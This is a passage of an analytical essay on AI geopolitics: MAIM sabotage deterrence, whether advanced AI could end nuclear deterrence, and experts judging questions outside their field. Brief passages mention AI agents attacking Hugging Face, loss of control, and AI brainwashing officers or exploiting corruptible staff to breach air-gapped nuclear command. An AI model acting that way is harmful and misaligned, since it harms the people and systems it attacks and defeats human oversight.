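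He describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and take it for a dash to superintelligence, or it might miss a real dash altogether. Even good intelligence would produce many mistakes of the first kind if real bids are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid, and that analysts would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it weren't. An alarm would then be right only about a third of the time:

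0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

Arnold's premise draws on his expertise in secrecy and misjudgment between states, but also on claims about what drives AI progress, where he has less expertise. The DeepSeek episode is public knowledge, though, and doesn't depend on his authority. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute also expresses doubt that either side could tell when superintelligence, or a recursion, had arrived.

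Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is a problem with any race to superintelligence, not MAIM in particular. They are partly right, since a government with no doctrine might also panic and attack. But a doctrine of attacking threatening projects gives officials a plan to carry out when an alarm comes in, and about two-thirds of the alarms in the example are false.

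Hendrycks and Khoja's remedy is inspections, which rivals would accept because the alternative is sabotage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already called this circular in his essay *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, but it needs that threat to get the inspections that would let it see. To avoid this problem, Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with ordinary spying and adding inspections later, which would work only if spies can see enough at the start.

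### A lead, and the time to stop it

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that any state would pull decisively ahead. They pointed out that China was then only about six months behind and that progress had been steady enough for others to keep up. China could also steal a finished model. Both work on AI policy, so this dispute, which is mostly about capabilities, is much closer to their field than deterrence is.

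Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one, leaving rivals "in the dust". Their evidence is mainly that the heads of AI companies expect something like this, which is weak support given what those people stand to gain. Their better argument is that states can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. This argument holds even if a recursion is fairly unlikely, and METR's finding about the faster pace of improvement at Anthropic makes it somewhat stronger.

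A commenter who defended the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article also argued that theft can serve the same purpose as sabotage without breaking anything, because China would narrow the gap with the United States by stealing an American model. Theft might also frighten Washington less than a missile would. But it wouldn't help with the other danger, losing control of the AI, because two states would then have the dangerous system instead of one.

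Abecassis accepted that a recursion might be fast but drew the opposite conclusion. He works at an AI safety organisation, but he based his critique on deterrence theory, drawing on earlier work by Mazarr. He listed seven conditions for successful deterrence. The forbidden act must be impossible without crossing the red line, and the deterring state must be able to watch that line and explain where it is. Its ability and will to attack must be believable. The damage from an attack must outweigh what the other side stands to gain, and the other side must weigh harms and benefits when it decides what to do.

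Abecassis thinks MAIM's main weakness is the red line. Hendrycks had suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Abecassis objects that such research might move too quickly for a rival to identify and respond to, and that even if it didn't, this would be the last possible moment to react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line without ever clearly crossing it.

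Hendrycks and Khoja think he fears a recursion lasting days or weeks. They say most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. They are therefore answering an argument from deterrence theory with a forecast about AI. Studying the Cold War could not confirm or refute that forecast, because the seven conditions are the same whether a recursion takes a week or a decade. A deterrence specialist would be the wrong person for a legislator's aide to ask to referee this exchange.

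A capability forecaster would tell her that the reply fairly summarizes what forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, believe. But these forecasts are untested, and deterrence has to work in the fast cases as well as the typical one. A forecaster might have a median of 12 months and be 80% sure that the true figure lies between three months and four years. If the remaining 20% is split evenly, that forecast still gives a 10% chance to less than three months, and a government that thinks its survival is at stake won't ignore that chance.

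Whether a rival has "plenty of time" also depends on how long it needs to respond, which can't be learned from a forecast about AI. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American aircraft detected radioactive traces within weeks, yet according to the Modern War Institute article some senior American officials still doubted that their monopoly was over. A recursion would not leave even that kind of physical evidence. Suppose Beijing took two months to notice one, two more to be convinced and another to prepare an attack. A recursion that took five months would be finished by then, even though five months is within the forecast of "months to years". An intelligence analyst would be the right person to judge whether those delays are realistic.

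The two replies are also in tension, because the reply to Wildeford and Delaney requires a recursion fast enough to turn a lead of months into dominance, while the reply to Abecassis requires one slow enough for a rival to notice and stop. A recursion lasting about a year might satisfy both, but the case for MAIM weakens as the estimated length moves away from a year in either direction.

Abecassis also doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if someone corrupts one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted them. He admits the sample is small, and the players' assumptions about AI may have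 determined the results. The claim about saved copies is much better evidence, because any engineer who has run a large training job can check it.

The two sides are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja allow that if a recursion proves too late a red line, inspections could support earlier ones. Abecassis wants earlier ones from the start, set at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, so that nobody gets near a recursion. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, which he thinks is unavoidable because a model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to keep the useful progress and forbid only the dangerous part. Whether the two can be separated is again a question about the technology.

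### A prediction or a recommendation?

Some of the disagreement was about whether MAIM was a prediction of how states would behave or a recommendation for how they should. Wildeford and Delaney couldn't tell from the paper. The three proposers both predict and recommend it in their article for a general audience, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. They expect MAIM to become "the default regime" and also call it a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage". The commenter who defended the paper conceded that this "could have been clearer". The commenter thought that states can already watch and cripple each other's largest AI projects, and that they should keep it that way as the technology changes.

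The objections apply differently to MAIM as a prediction and MAIM as advice. Calling sabotage coercive doesn't refute a prediction that states will use it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are really complaining about the race, which is fair if MAIM is a prediction. But that reply doesn't defend the advice to leave AI projects open to attack. A country that follows this advice takes on a new risk, because if China can disable a datacentre, Russia or a criminal gang may be able to as well.

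Wildeford and Delaney also disputed the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and a near-certain reply, and found that MAIM clearly lacked most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this criticism misplaced because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. They conclude that MAIM can work even if it is unclear who carried out the sabotage.

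They are right that sabotage ruins a training run no matter who did it. But they also want small attacks to serve as warnings before bigger ones, and a warning is useless if the victim blames a software fault or the wrong country. They also argue that vague red lines can deter, citing American hints of a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack, which no rival has tested. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy against MAIM, because China would risk that nuclear response if it sabotaged an American datacentre by cyberattack. The comparison with Iran leaves out this risk, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

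Mazarr's version of this objection is harder to dismiss. He says the Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able and ready to strike first. Mazarr has spent his career on deterrence, and his objection is about how it works. Hendrycks and Khoja insist that the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid, but that doesn't answer his objection.

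Settling the technical questions would resolve only part of the dispute. Suppose everyone learned tomorrow that a recursion would take a year and that spies would detect it in the first week. Abecassis's worry about speed would disappear, along with most of Arnold's objection and much of Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about a decisive lead. It would still be unclear whether a threatened state would stop, whether its rival would dare to attack, and whether the victim would hit back. These strategic questions probably make up most of the remaining disagreement. The confusion over prediction and recommendation accounts for less, but it is the only part the proposers could have cleared up themselves with a few more sentences.

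### Restraint and resilience instead

Mazarr later proposed an alternative that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development and would work together on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's progress closely, and the United States would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. The plan mainly depends on resilience, which means dispersing and hardening datacentres so that nobody could gain from striking them, and preparing power grids, hospitals and the public for AI-enabled attacks.

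Judging this plan requires forecasts about AI as well as strategic judgment, and Mazarr makes three. He expects superintelligence to come gradually, through "a thousand incremental steps"; to be jagged, arriving in some fields years before others; and to be reached by diverse routes, because language models of the present kind probably won't be enough. If he is right, no single moment will give one country total dominance, and nobody will have much reason to start a preventive war. Mazarr is an authority on deterrence, but the aide would want a machine-learning researcher's opinion on these forecasts. It is easier to accept a strategist's judgment on one of his supporting arguments, that new discoveries take years to test, manufacture and put to military use.

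Mazarr's plan works best if progress is slow, just as MAIM works best if progress takes about a year. If progress is sudden, watching China closely would still be useful, but a promise not to attack would be hard to believe from a government that thought it was about to lose everything. "Not falling decisively behind" might mean not falling behind by even a few months. Dispersed and hardened datacentres would protect a runaway project from the only people who could stop it.

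Mazarr also seems inconsistent about how well leaders can judge AI progress. He and his RAND colleagues had argued against MAIM that the critical moment would be so hard to recognise that each side would watch the other with near paranoia. In support of his own plan, he says that leaders will notice how gradual progress is and calm down. Leaders might be paranoid under one policy and calm under the other, but he would need to explain why. His prediction that AI systems would soon start causing serious harm without any state intending it has held up better, since the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fits it well.

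### Would a faster race be safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, disagree about speed, and part of their disagreement concerns the Cold War. Kreps's example of a dangerous period of guesswork is 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's forces and clashed over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through such a period quickly would be safer, provided each side could see roughly what the other was doing from published test results and the size of its training runs.

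Brundage points out that companies which once held back a model for months of checks now often give outside testers only days or weeks, and he expects governments under pressure to cut corners in the same way. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can step in. He draws a different lesson from the Cold War, arguing that deterrence became fairly stable only after years of work on theory, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries, while AI could change the balance within weeks.

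Each side uses the history selectively, and both could be right about it. Ignorance made the early Cold War dangerous and took time to overcome. A faster race would shorten the period of ignorance but also leave less time to learn, and historians can't say which effect would be larger for AI without knowing how much faster the race would be.

Kreps and Brundage are very far apart on timelines. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so speeding up might remove a decade of uncertainty. Brundage, writing in 2025, predicted that AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On his timetable, barely two years were left to shorten, and speeding up further would mostly take time from safety work. Someone could accept both of their strategic arguments and still need the forecast to choose between their policies.

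Neither forecast looks very reliable. Brundage also expected AI to be superhuman at almost all coding by the end of 2025, yet in early 2026 even Kokotajlo, who usually predicts faster progress than most forecasters, didn't expect automated coding until 2028. Kreps's window is close to the dates given by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but that panel has repeatedly underestimated progress on tests whose forecast dates have passed.

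Her case has a second technical premise, which is that AGI itself will calm crises. She expects it to predict how an adversary would react to a blockade or where sanctions would hurt, and so give both sides a common picture of the risks. Mazarr, also a strategist, lists strategic decision-making among the fields that are too complex and too subject to chance for a very intelligent AI to transform. Neither can settle this from knowledge of international relations. A partial test, before any government relies on the answer, would be to have AI systems forecast the next few years of crises and score them against the best human forecasters.

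## Who can say whether advanced AI would end nuclear deterrence?

MAIM starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and the case for racing rests on much the same claim. Against a rival with nuclear weapons, this mixed premise holds only if the leading state could use AI to remove the rival's ability to retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace have written together on whether AI could do this. In their 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, one of them remarks that nuclear specialists know their own field but aren't necessarily up to date on AI breakthroughs.

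### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

James Fearon, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, so that assuming a more capable system is not enough to rebut his argument.

Fearon begins with the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it. Before 1945, a country like that would have needed a strong ally. Fearon concludes that even an enormous AI-driven economic boom wouldn't let a state conquer a nuclear rival, because the rival's safety no longer depends on its relative size.

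To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroys the rival's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence against what the rival launches. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions.

A strike with 1,000 steps that must all succeed, each 99.9% reliable, would work about 37% of the time if failures were independent. But an attacker could give every step an equally reliable backup, which would cut each step's chance of failure to one in a million and raise the plan's chance of success to 99.9%. Backups don't help if one mistake affects everything, such as a wrong belief about what an enemy submarine sounds like. An attacker might discover such a mistake only by carrying out the strike,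 so being unable to test the plan is a stronger reason to doubt it would work than the number of steps.

The defender can also make the problem harder. It can build decoys, keep bombers in the air, choose patrol routes at random and disconnect its command computers from outside networks. It can deliver weapons in other ways too. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defences, is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal. A state that faced a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, much as gangs smuggle drugs.

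Some of these remedies are alarming. A bomb hidden in a foreign city, for example, could go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands. Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would bring new dangers, so his argument allows that deterrence could survive and still leave everyone less safe.

### Limits on an imaginary machine

Fearon compares much of the debate to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If someone suggests that an AI could seize a country's nuclear command system, he answers that the country could air-gap it. If the AI could instead brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, he has no answer, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's five biggest problems. He says that if we may assume any power that physics allows, no policy can protect us, and the only rational course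 would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to build AI would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, makes a similar complaint about a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. They predict that leaders won't be able to trust even their best intelligence, and that machines will kill with great precision and little uncertainty. Lindsay, who studies technology and war, points out that anything follows from a contradiction. But both predictions could be true if only one side is blind, and people worry that a large lead in AI would create that situation.

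Fearon proposes asking what a superintelligence could not do, and suggests several bounds. They are reasonable, but each leaves something open:

| Bound | Fearon's example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | Nobody will invent faster-than-light travel | Every weapon that physics allows |
| Randomness | A general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private | Watching where the troops go after the toss |
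| Complexity and missing information | Nobody can predict whether a war in 2028 would turn nuclear | Narrower tasks with good data, such as following one launcher for an hour |
| Collective action | A brilliant drone design still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions | Automated factories, or a government that reorganises quickly |

His exchange about command systems also considers only an air gap that holds and an AI that can brainwash officers, leaving out a contractor who plugs in an infected device. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that weren't connected to the internet, probably on a USB stick. An AI could do the same without godlike powers if it were good at finding careless or corruptible people. Air-gapping is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't set a limit on what an AI could do.

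### What computer science rules out

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues from the mathematics of computing. His book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines the hope that enough sensors and computers will show a commander everything on the battlefield. That would require sensor fusion, which combines reports from satellites, radar, sonar and other sources into one picture. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons for doubting that sensor fusion can work well enough for a disarming strike.

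First, some of the data will be false, because sensors fail and enemies plant lies. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of which ones are reliable. More data can't fully supply this theory, since the new data might be unreliable too.

The second reason is computational complexity, or how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose two underwater listening stations each detect 20 objects, and an analyst wants to know which detections belong to the same vessel. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair them up, but a standard algorithm finds the best pairing almost instantly. With three or more stations, no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved it. Each extra sensor rules out some wrong answers, but it also adds to the computation, which can grow faster than anyone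 can add computers.

These results mostly concern the worst case. Lin points out that real battlefields may present easier cases, and that a nearly optimal answer often takes far less computing. *10 quick takes about AGI* denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on what AI can do, because the theory's results mainly describe fully general methods as problems grow without limit. China has only a handful of missile submarines, so a navy looking for them doesn't need a method that works for a million. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, adds that arguments from complexity leave out extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

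However, nearly optimal may not be good enough for a disarming strike. An attacker who finds all but one of those submarines still faces about a dozen missiles. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that even approximate methods have fundamental limits on some problems, but someone would have to show that hunting submarines is one of them.

Lin quotes Geist as saying that computers "cannot be counted upon" to lift the fog of war, which is a fair conclusion from the mathematics. Fearon credits Geist with the stronger claim that we can be certain AGI won't solve the sensor problem. Worst-case results can't support that claim, because they don't show that a particular ocean on a particular day is a hard case.

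Geist and Alvin Moon tried to generalise the approach in a 2025 RAND working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. According to Fearon, it discusses limits from physics as well as from computational complexity. No machine will ever do what physics forbids, but a machine may still solve the cases that matter of a computationally hard problem, even though no machine has a fast method that always works. Either kind of limit can lie far above anything humans can do. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* imagines an AI equivalent to 10 trillion very clever people thinking at 100 times human speed. Military planners should take little comfort from the fact that such an AI wouldn't be omniscient.

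Geist's better argument is that the defender can use AI too. He describes "fog-of-war machines," systems for deceiving an enemy's sensors. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* explains that these could include faked radio signals, spoofed radar and objects built to fool image-recognition software. A navy could also send out underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine, according to the Modern War Institute article. Lin notes that the defender knows its own submarines best and can test its tricks against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess what the tricks will be. When radar exposed bombers, air forces responded by jamming it and flying low.

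Past predictions also give some reason for doubt. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force said it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. That quarter-century is over, and both armies in Ukraine have still been fooling each other with decoys. But the general was predicting what human engineers would achieve, and a defender may lose its advantage in deception if its AI is years behind the attacker's.

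### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects such a gap. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines a billion superintelligent scientists working on weapons and says that older militaries would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He thinks the side with this advantage could probably destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent before it could be fired. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers, and the attacker could also have millions or billions of mouse-sized drones and millions of missile interceptors. He says that "no godlike advances are necessary", so he would presumably reject the comparison with Calvinball.

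This argument is strongest on the speed of research. If AI made research on underwater sensing ten times faster, a decade would bring a century of progress at the old rate. A missile submarine that enters service today may patrol for 40 years. Fearon's countermeasures address threats he can describe, but the defender might have to counter one that nobody has thought of yet.

Some strategists share the worry. Lin's review quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, who warns that widespread sensors and big data analysis are making retaliatory forces vulnerable. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading nuclear scholars said in 2006 that mutual assured destruction was nearing its end, and repeated the claim 17 years later. The dispute therefore isn't simply between AI experts and strategists.

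Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that military planners have long considered a first strike against an enemy's nuclear forces. If it worked, it could start and end a great-power war within hours. This weakens one of Fearon's replies. He says a cyberattack would disable a rival's command system only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. But disabling the system for a few hours might give the attacker enough time for a first strike.

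Fearon also treats a disarming strike and a perfect defence as alternatives, each of which would have to work almost completely. An attacker could combine weaker versions of both. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and a first strike destroys 90% of them, leaving 30. An attack on the command system stops half of those from launching, and missile defences shoot down 80% of the 15 that do launch, so three get through. None of these measures is near perfect, and the attacker could have improved each gradually.

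Three nuclear explosions would still be among the worst disasters in history, and the attacker would have to trust percentages that it couldn't test. The measures could also fail together, for example if the rival had moved half its weapons somewhere the attacker never looked. An attack on the command system might cause the launch it was meant to prevent. According to the Modern War Institute article, Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet-era system that passes launch authority down the ranks if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. In 2022 North Korea declared that a threat to its command system would trigger a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately".

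A state doesn't have to carry out a strike to benefit from being able to limit the damage, because the ability might be enough for coercion. Fearon himself says that nuclear weapons turn a conflict between great powers from a wrestling match into an auction, which goes to whichever side will run the greater risk of nuclear war. If a government weighs its gains against its expected losses, then roughly:

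highest risk it will accept = value of what is at stake ÷ loss in a nuclear war

Suppose two governments each value a disputed island at 1 and put the loss from a nuclear war at 100. Each will accept a risk of war of up to 1%. If AI lets one of them cut its expected loss to 10, it will accept a risk of up to 10%, more than its rival will. But if the dispute is over the weaker government's survival, which that government values at 20, the weaker government will accept a risk of up to 20%, more than the stronger one will.

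AI could weaken deterrence in disputes over lesser interests and leave it largely intact where a nuclear state's survival is at stake. Fearon accepts that AI might make a first strike more likely to succeed, but he expects rivals to respond by protecting their forces better. He guesses that few leaders would plan a first strike outside a crisis, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. His case against conquest is therefore stronger than his case against coercion, where a modest advantage could matter.

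### Friction on the battlefield

Nuclear weapons aren't the only obstacle to a quick victory. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that war would limit what the first country with AGI could gain from it. He says he isn't equipped to judge with confidence how likely AGI is to arrive soon, but he asks what would follow if it did. He considers superior intelligence and superior speed separately.

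Intelligence helps less in war than one might expect, because competent enemies make themselves unpredictable. Germany conquered France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the German army. An AGI might have identified the German plan as the best gamble available, but it would still have been a gamble. Weisiger also says that no amount of intelligence can "reason around a well-prepared defense", and that a new military AI might have blind spots for its enemies to exploit.

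An army that used AI to act faster would gain some advantage, but its enemy would adapt. In Ukraine, both armies have answered drones with jamming and netting. Effective weapons become targets, so an army can use them only as fast as its factories can replace them. Even after a clear victory, the winner has to get people to obey. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger concludes that first-mover advantages would be fairly small, and that a race would be destabilising mainly if leaders believed those advantages were large.

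This is a good argument about wars between well-matched armies, which provide most of its evidence. But the case for a decisive advantage is that a large enough lead in AI would leave the armies badly mismatched. In 1991 the American-led coalition's ground offensive against Iraq led to a ceasefire within 100 hours, and Weisiger accepts that armies unprepared for modern war shouldn't fight an elite opponent. He also says that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, which is true today, but Aschenbrenner expects that to change. Friction is still a reason to doubt that a disarming strike would work, because the attacker would have to overcome it everywhere at once.

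### Who can answer which part?

A strategist can sometimes set limits on what AI could achieve without forecasting AI. No machine, however intelligent, will beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, because careful play always secures at least a draw. If hiding nuclear weapons is similar, Fearon is right whatever the laboratories build. In chess, however, a much stronger player reliably wins, even though nobody can say in advance how. To know which game hiding submarines resembles, the aide would need to answer two questions about physics and engineering: whether submarines leave traces that a sensor could pick up, and how cheaply a navy could fake those traces.

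Fearon is fairly open about the limits of his knowledge. He says he would be surprised if there were no clever way to make a state's nuclear communications impenetrable, and that he doesn't know how important some of the radio links are. The aide should take the first point to a cryptographer and the second to someone who has worked on nuclear command.

He also says that his argument doesn't depend critically on when AGI or superintelligence arrives. That's reasonable, since a decoy would be as useful in 2050 as in 2030. But his argument does depend on how fast one country pulls ahead compared with how fast its rival can respond. A navy may be able to add decoys within a year or two, but a new class of submarine takes much longer. The attacker would also need time to build millions of interceptors, so a fast takeoff in software wouldn't immediately make a disarming strike possible. Capability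 forecasters can help estimate how long each side would need.

Unlike Weisiger, Lindsay makes a forecast. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, mainly because he thinks computers don't care about anything and so can't exercise judgment as people do. His training in international security gives him no special authority on this question. Even if he is right that no single system will surpass people at everything, an AI could still track submarines, because that doesn't require caring about anything.

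A forecaster who predicts a disarming strike has the opposite problem. Aschenbrenner's claim that better sensors could locate submarines is a forecast about technology, which he is qualified to make. His claim that the advantage would be decisive also depends on how many submarines are at sea at once, what their crews do if they lose contact with headquarters, and how quickly a government under attack can launch. Knowing how fast AI is improving doesn't answer any of these questions. Much of the information is secret, so forecasters and strategists without access to it are partly guessing. Legislators can sometimes get classified briefings, and these questions would be worth raising in one.

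On the public evidence, a reliable disarming strike against a large, well-hidden arsenal looks unlikely, even with much better AI. Small arsenals are more exposed, and a gradual loss of confidence in retaliation is more plausible than a sudden end to deterrence. These judgments apply only to states using AI that they control. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that might threaten security as agents in their own right. Deterrence works on governments because they fear losing their cities, which might not matter to an AI pursuing its own goals.

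## When may an expert in one field judge a question in another?

Few people in these disputes are as reluctant as Fearon to comment on subjects outside their field. Mazarr, a deterrence specialist, forecasts how superintelligence will arrive, and Hendrycks and Khoja, who work on AI safety, predict what governments would do under threat of attack. The premises that matter most in AI strategy are mixed, so if the legislator's aide ignored everything experts say outside their own fields, she would have almost nobody left to ask about them.

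Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, named the practice of experts passing judgment in a field where they have no expertise, and philosophers have argued about it since. Ballantyne's main example is Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against nuclear weapons, and later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested this and found no such benefit, he accused them of fraud and careless work.

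Ballantyne holds that an expert has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Experts don't have to be right. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, even though many of his views were mistaken. Someone can also have the evidence without the skill. A China specialist could read every published test score for AI models and still not know how to tell whether the answers were in a model's training data.

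Pauling clearly left his own field. Ballantyne is more concerned about what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. To explain what killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers have to combine palaeontology with geology, climatology and oceanography. A question can also become hybridized while a field is working on it. Philosophers studied free will mainly with definitions and thought experiments until the 1980s, when neuroscientists and psychologists began to publish relevant evidence. After that, a philosopher who still used only the old methods was trespassing. The mixed premises in AI strategy are hybridized questions too, so a strategist who decides alone whether sabotage would stop a training run is trespassing, even though sabotage is part of his subject.

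A trespasser who realises what she has done learns that she reached her answer without some of the relevant evidence or skill. Ballantyne thinks this gives her a reason to be less confident, even though she has learned nothing new about the question itself. He doesn't say how much less confident she should be. He accepts that a mechanic who has run a reliable five-minute test on an engine can ignore a second test that takes hours, because she knows that the first test is good enough on its own. But an expert who knows that a question is hybridized has reason to doubt that her own field's methods are enough.

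He objects to holding confident opinions about other fields, not to investigating them. An expert can learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when scientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. Or she can stick to a narrower question, for example by speaking conditionally. Without claiming to know how long takeoff will last, a deterrence scholar can say that no rival could react in time if it lasted two months. Conditional answers like this are useful to the aide because they show her what she still needs to find out. The narrower question may also be hybridized, though, since how fast a rival can react depends partly on its surveillance technology.

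### Three defences

Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer, and thinks each of them works only occasionally.

The first defence for judging a question in another field is that the field has nothing relevant to contribute. This defence works against astrology. But people are quick to dismiss research they have never done, and finding out that a field is worthless takes either a lot of study or the word of someone who has studied it. An AI researcher might say that deterrence theory is worthless because nobody has tested it on a nuclear war. To justify that opinion, she would need to know what deterrence theorists have learned from conventional wars and failed threats, and once she had learned that, she would hardly be an outsider to the field.

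A trespasser could say instead that the evidence from his own field settles the question. Ballantyne replies that if it did, well-informed people would probably have stopped arguing. That reply seems too quick when the trespasser is arguing that a plan would fail. If a treaty depends on a physically impossible sensor, a physicist can reject it without knowing anything about diplomacy, because one false premise is enough to make the plan fail. To show that the treaty would work, she would also need the expertise of diplomats.

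Ballantyne expects the third defence, that the trespasser's skills carry over, to be among the most common. Psychologists have studied this kind of transfer for more than a century. In one experiment, boys fired BB guns at a target under water. Those who had first heard an explanation of refraction adapted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But the two tasks were nearly identical, and skills often don't transfer when tasks differ more. Brazilian children who could do sums while selling peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper in a classroom. People also apply skills to problems they don't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters answered with a number, including one boy who added up the animals and said 36.

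Some of the evidence is more favorable to experts who judge questions outside their field. In another study that Ballantyne describes, historians and high-school students interpreted conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but the historians as a group still did better than the students. Superforecasters also matched the specialists in the 2022 tournament, which suggests that skill with probabilities transfers fairly well to questions that resolve soon.

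A trespasser who relies on this defence should have a track record like the superforecasters'. Ballantyne compares one without such a record to a classical pianist who claims he can play bebop without having studied jazz. The obvious test is to ask him to play. But someone who knows too little to answer a question well usually also knows too little to realise it, so many trespassers will never suspect that they need to test their judgment.

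Ballantyne recommends that experts who trespass on another field work with a colleague from it. If the colleague tests an answer and thinks it sounds right, the trespasser has more reason to believe it. Ballantyne admits that an outsider can't easily tell whether the colleague is representative. A forecaster asking about AI and nuclear deterrence would be fairly reassured by Fearon but worried by Gottemoeller.

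### Authority and borders

Ballantyne's argument addresses trespassers who know they are trespassing, and Pauling apparently never did. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, seeks an explanation that also covers oblivious trespassers and makes their expertise part of the problem. He argues that trespassing abuses an expert's authority and neglects novices' vulnerability. People believed Pauling about vitamin C because he was a great scientist, and most of them couldn't tell that his expertise was in another field. A relative with no scientific reputation who recommends vitamin C may know just as little, but nobody takes him for an authority.

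If DiPaolo is right, it matters who is listening. China specialists can correct the head of an AI company who tells them what Beijing will do, but most legislators can't. Disclaiming expertise may not help much. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses have to stay within their field, and that they can't get around this just by saying they are no longer speaking as experts.

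Experts can also do harm by keeping quiet about questions outside their field. According to *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, they may have a duty to speak up in a new kind of emergency, even though doing so would be irresponsible on a subject like vaccination. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith gives the example of the writer Zeynep Tufekci, who argued against official guidance on masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The health authorities later agreed with her.

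Smith mainly asks who decides where a field's borders lie. Ballantyne treats the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion. But Dawkins had made religion his main subject for at least a decade, and Smith doesn't see why religion should belong to philosophers any more than to clergy or sociologists. In practice, the members of a field recognise one another as experts, and they can do so even when none of them knows very much, which Smith calls "epistemic squatting". One of his examples is a school of macroeconomists who cited and promoted one another's work for decades, although he thinks their models bore little resemblance to reality.

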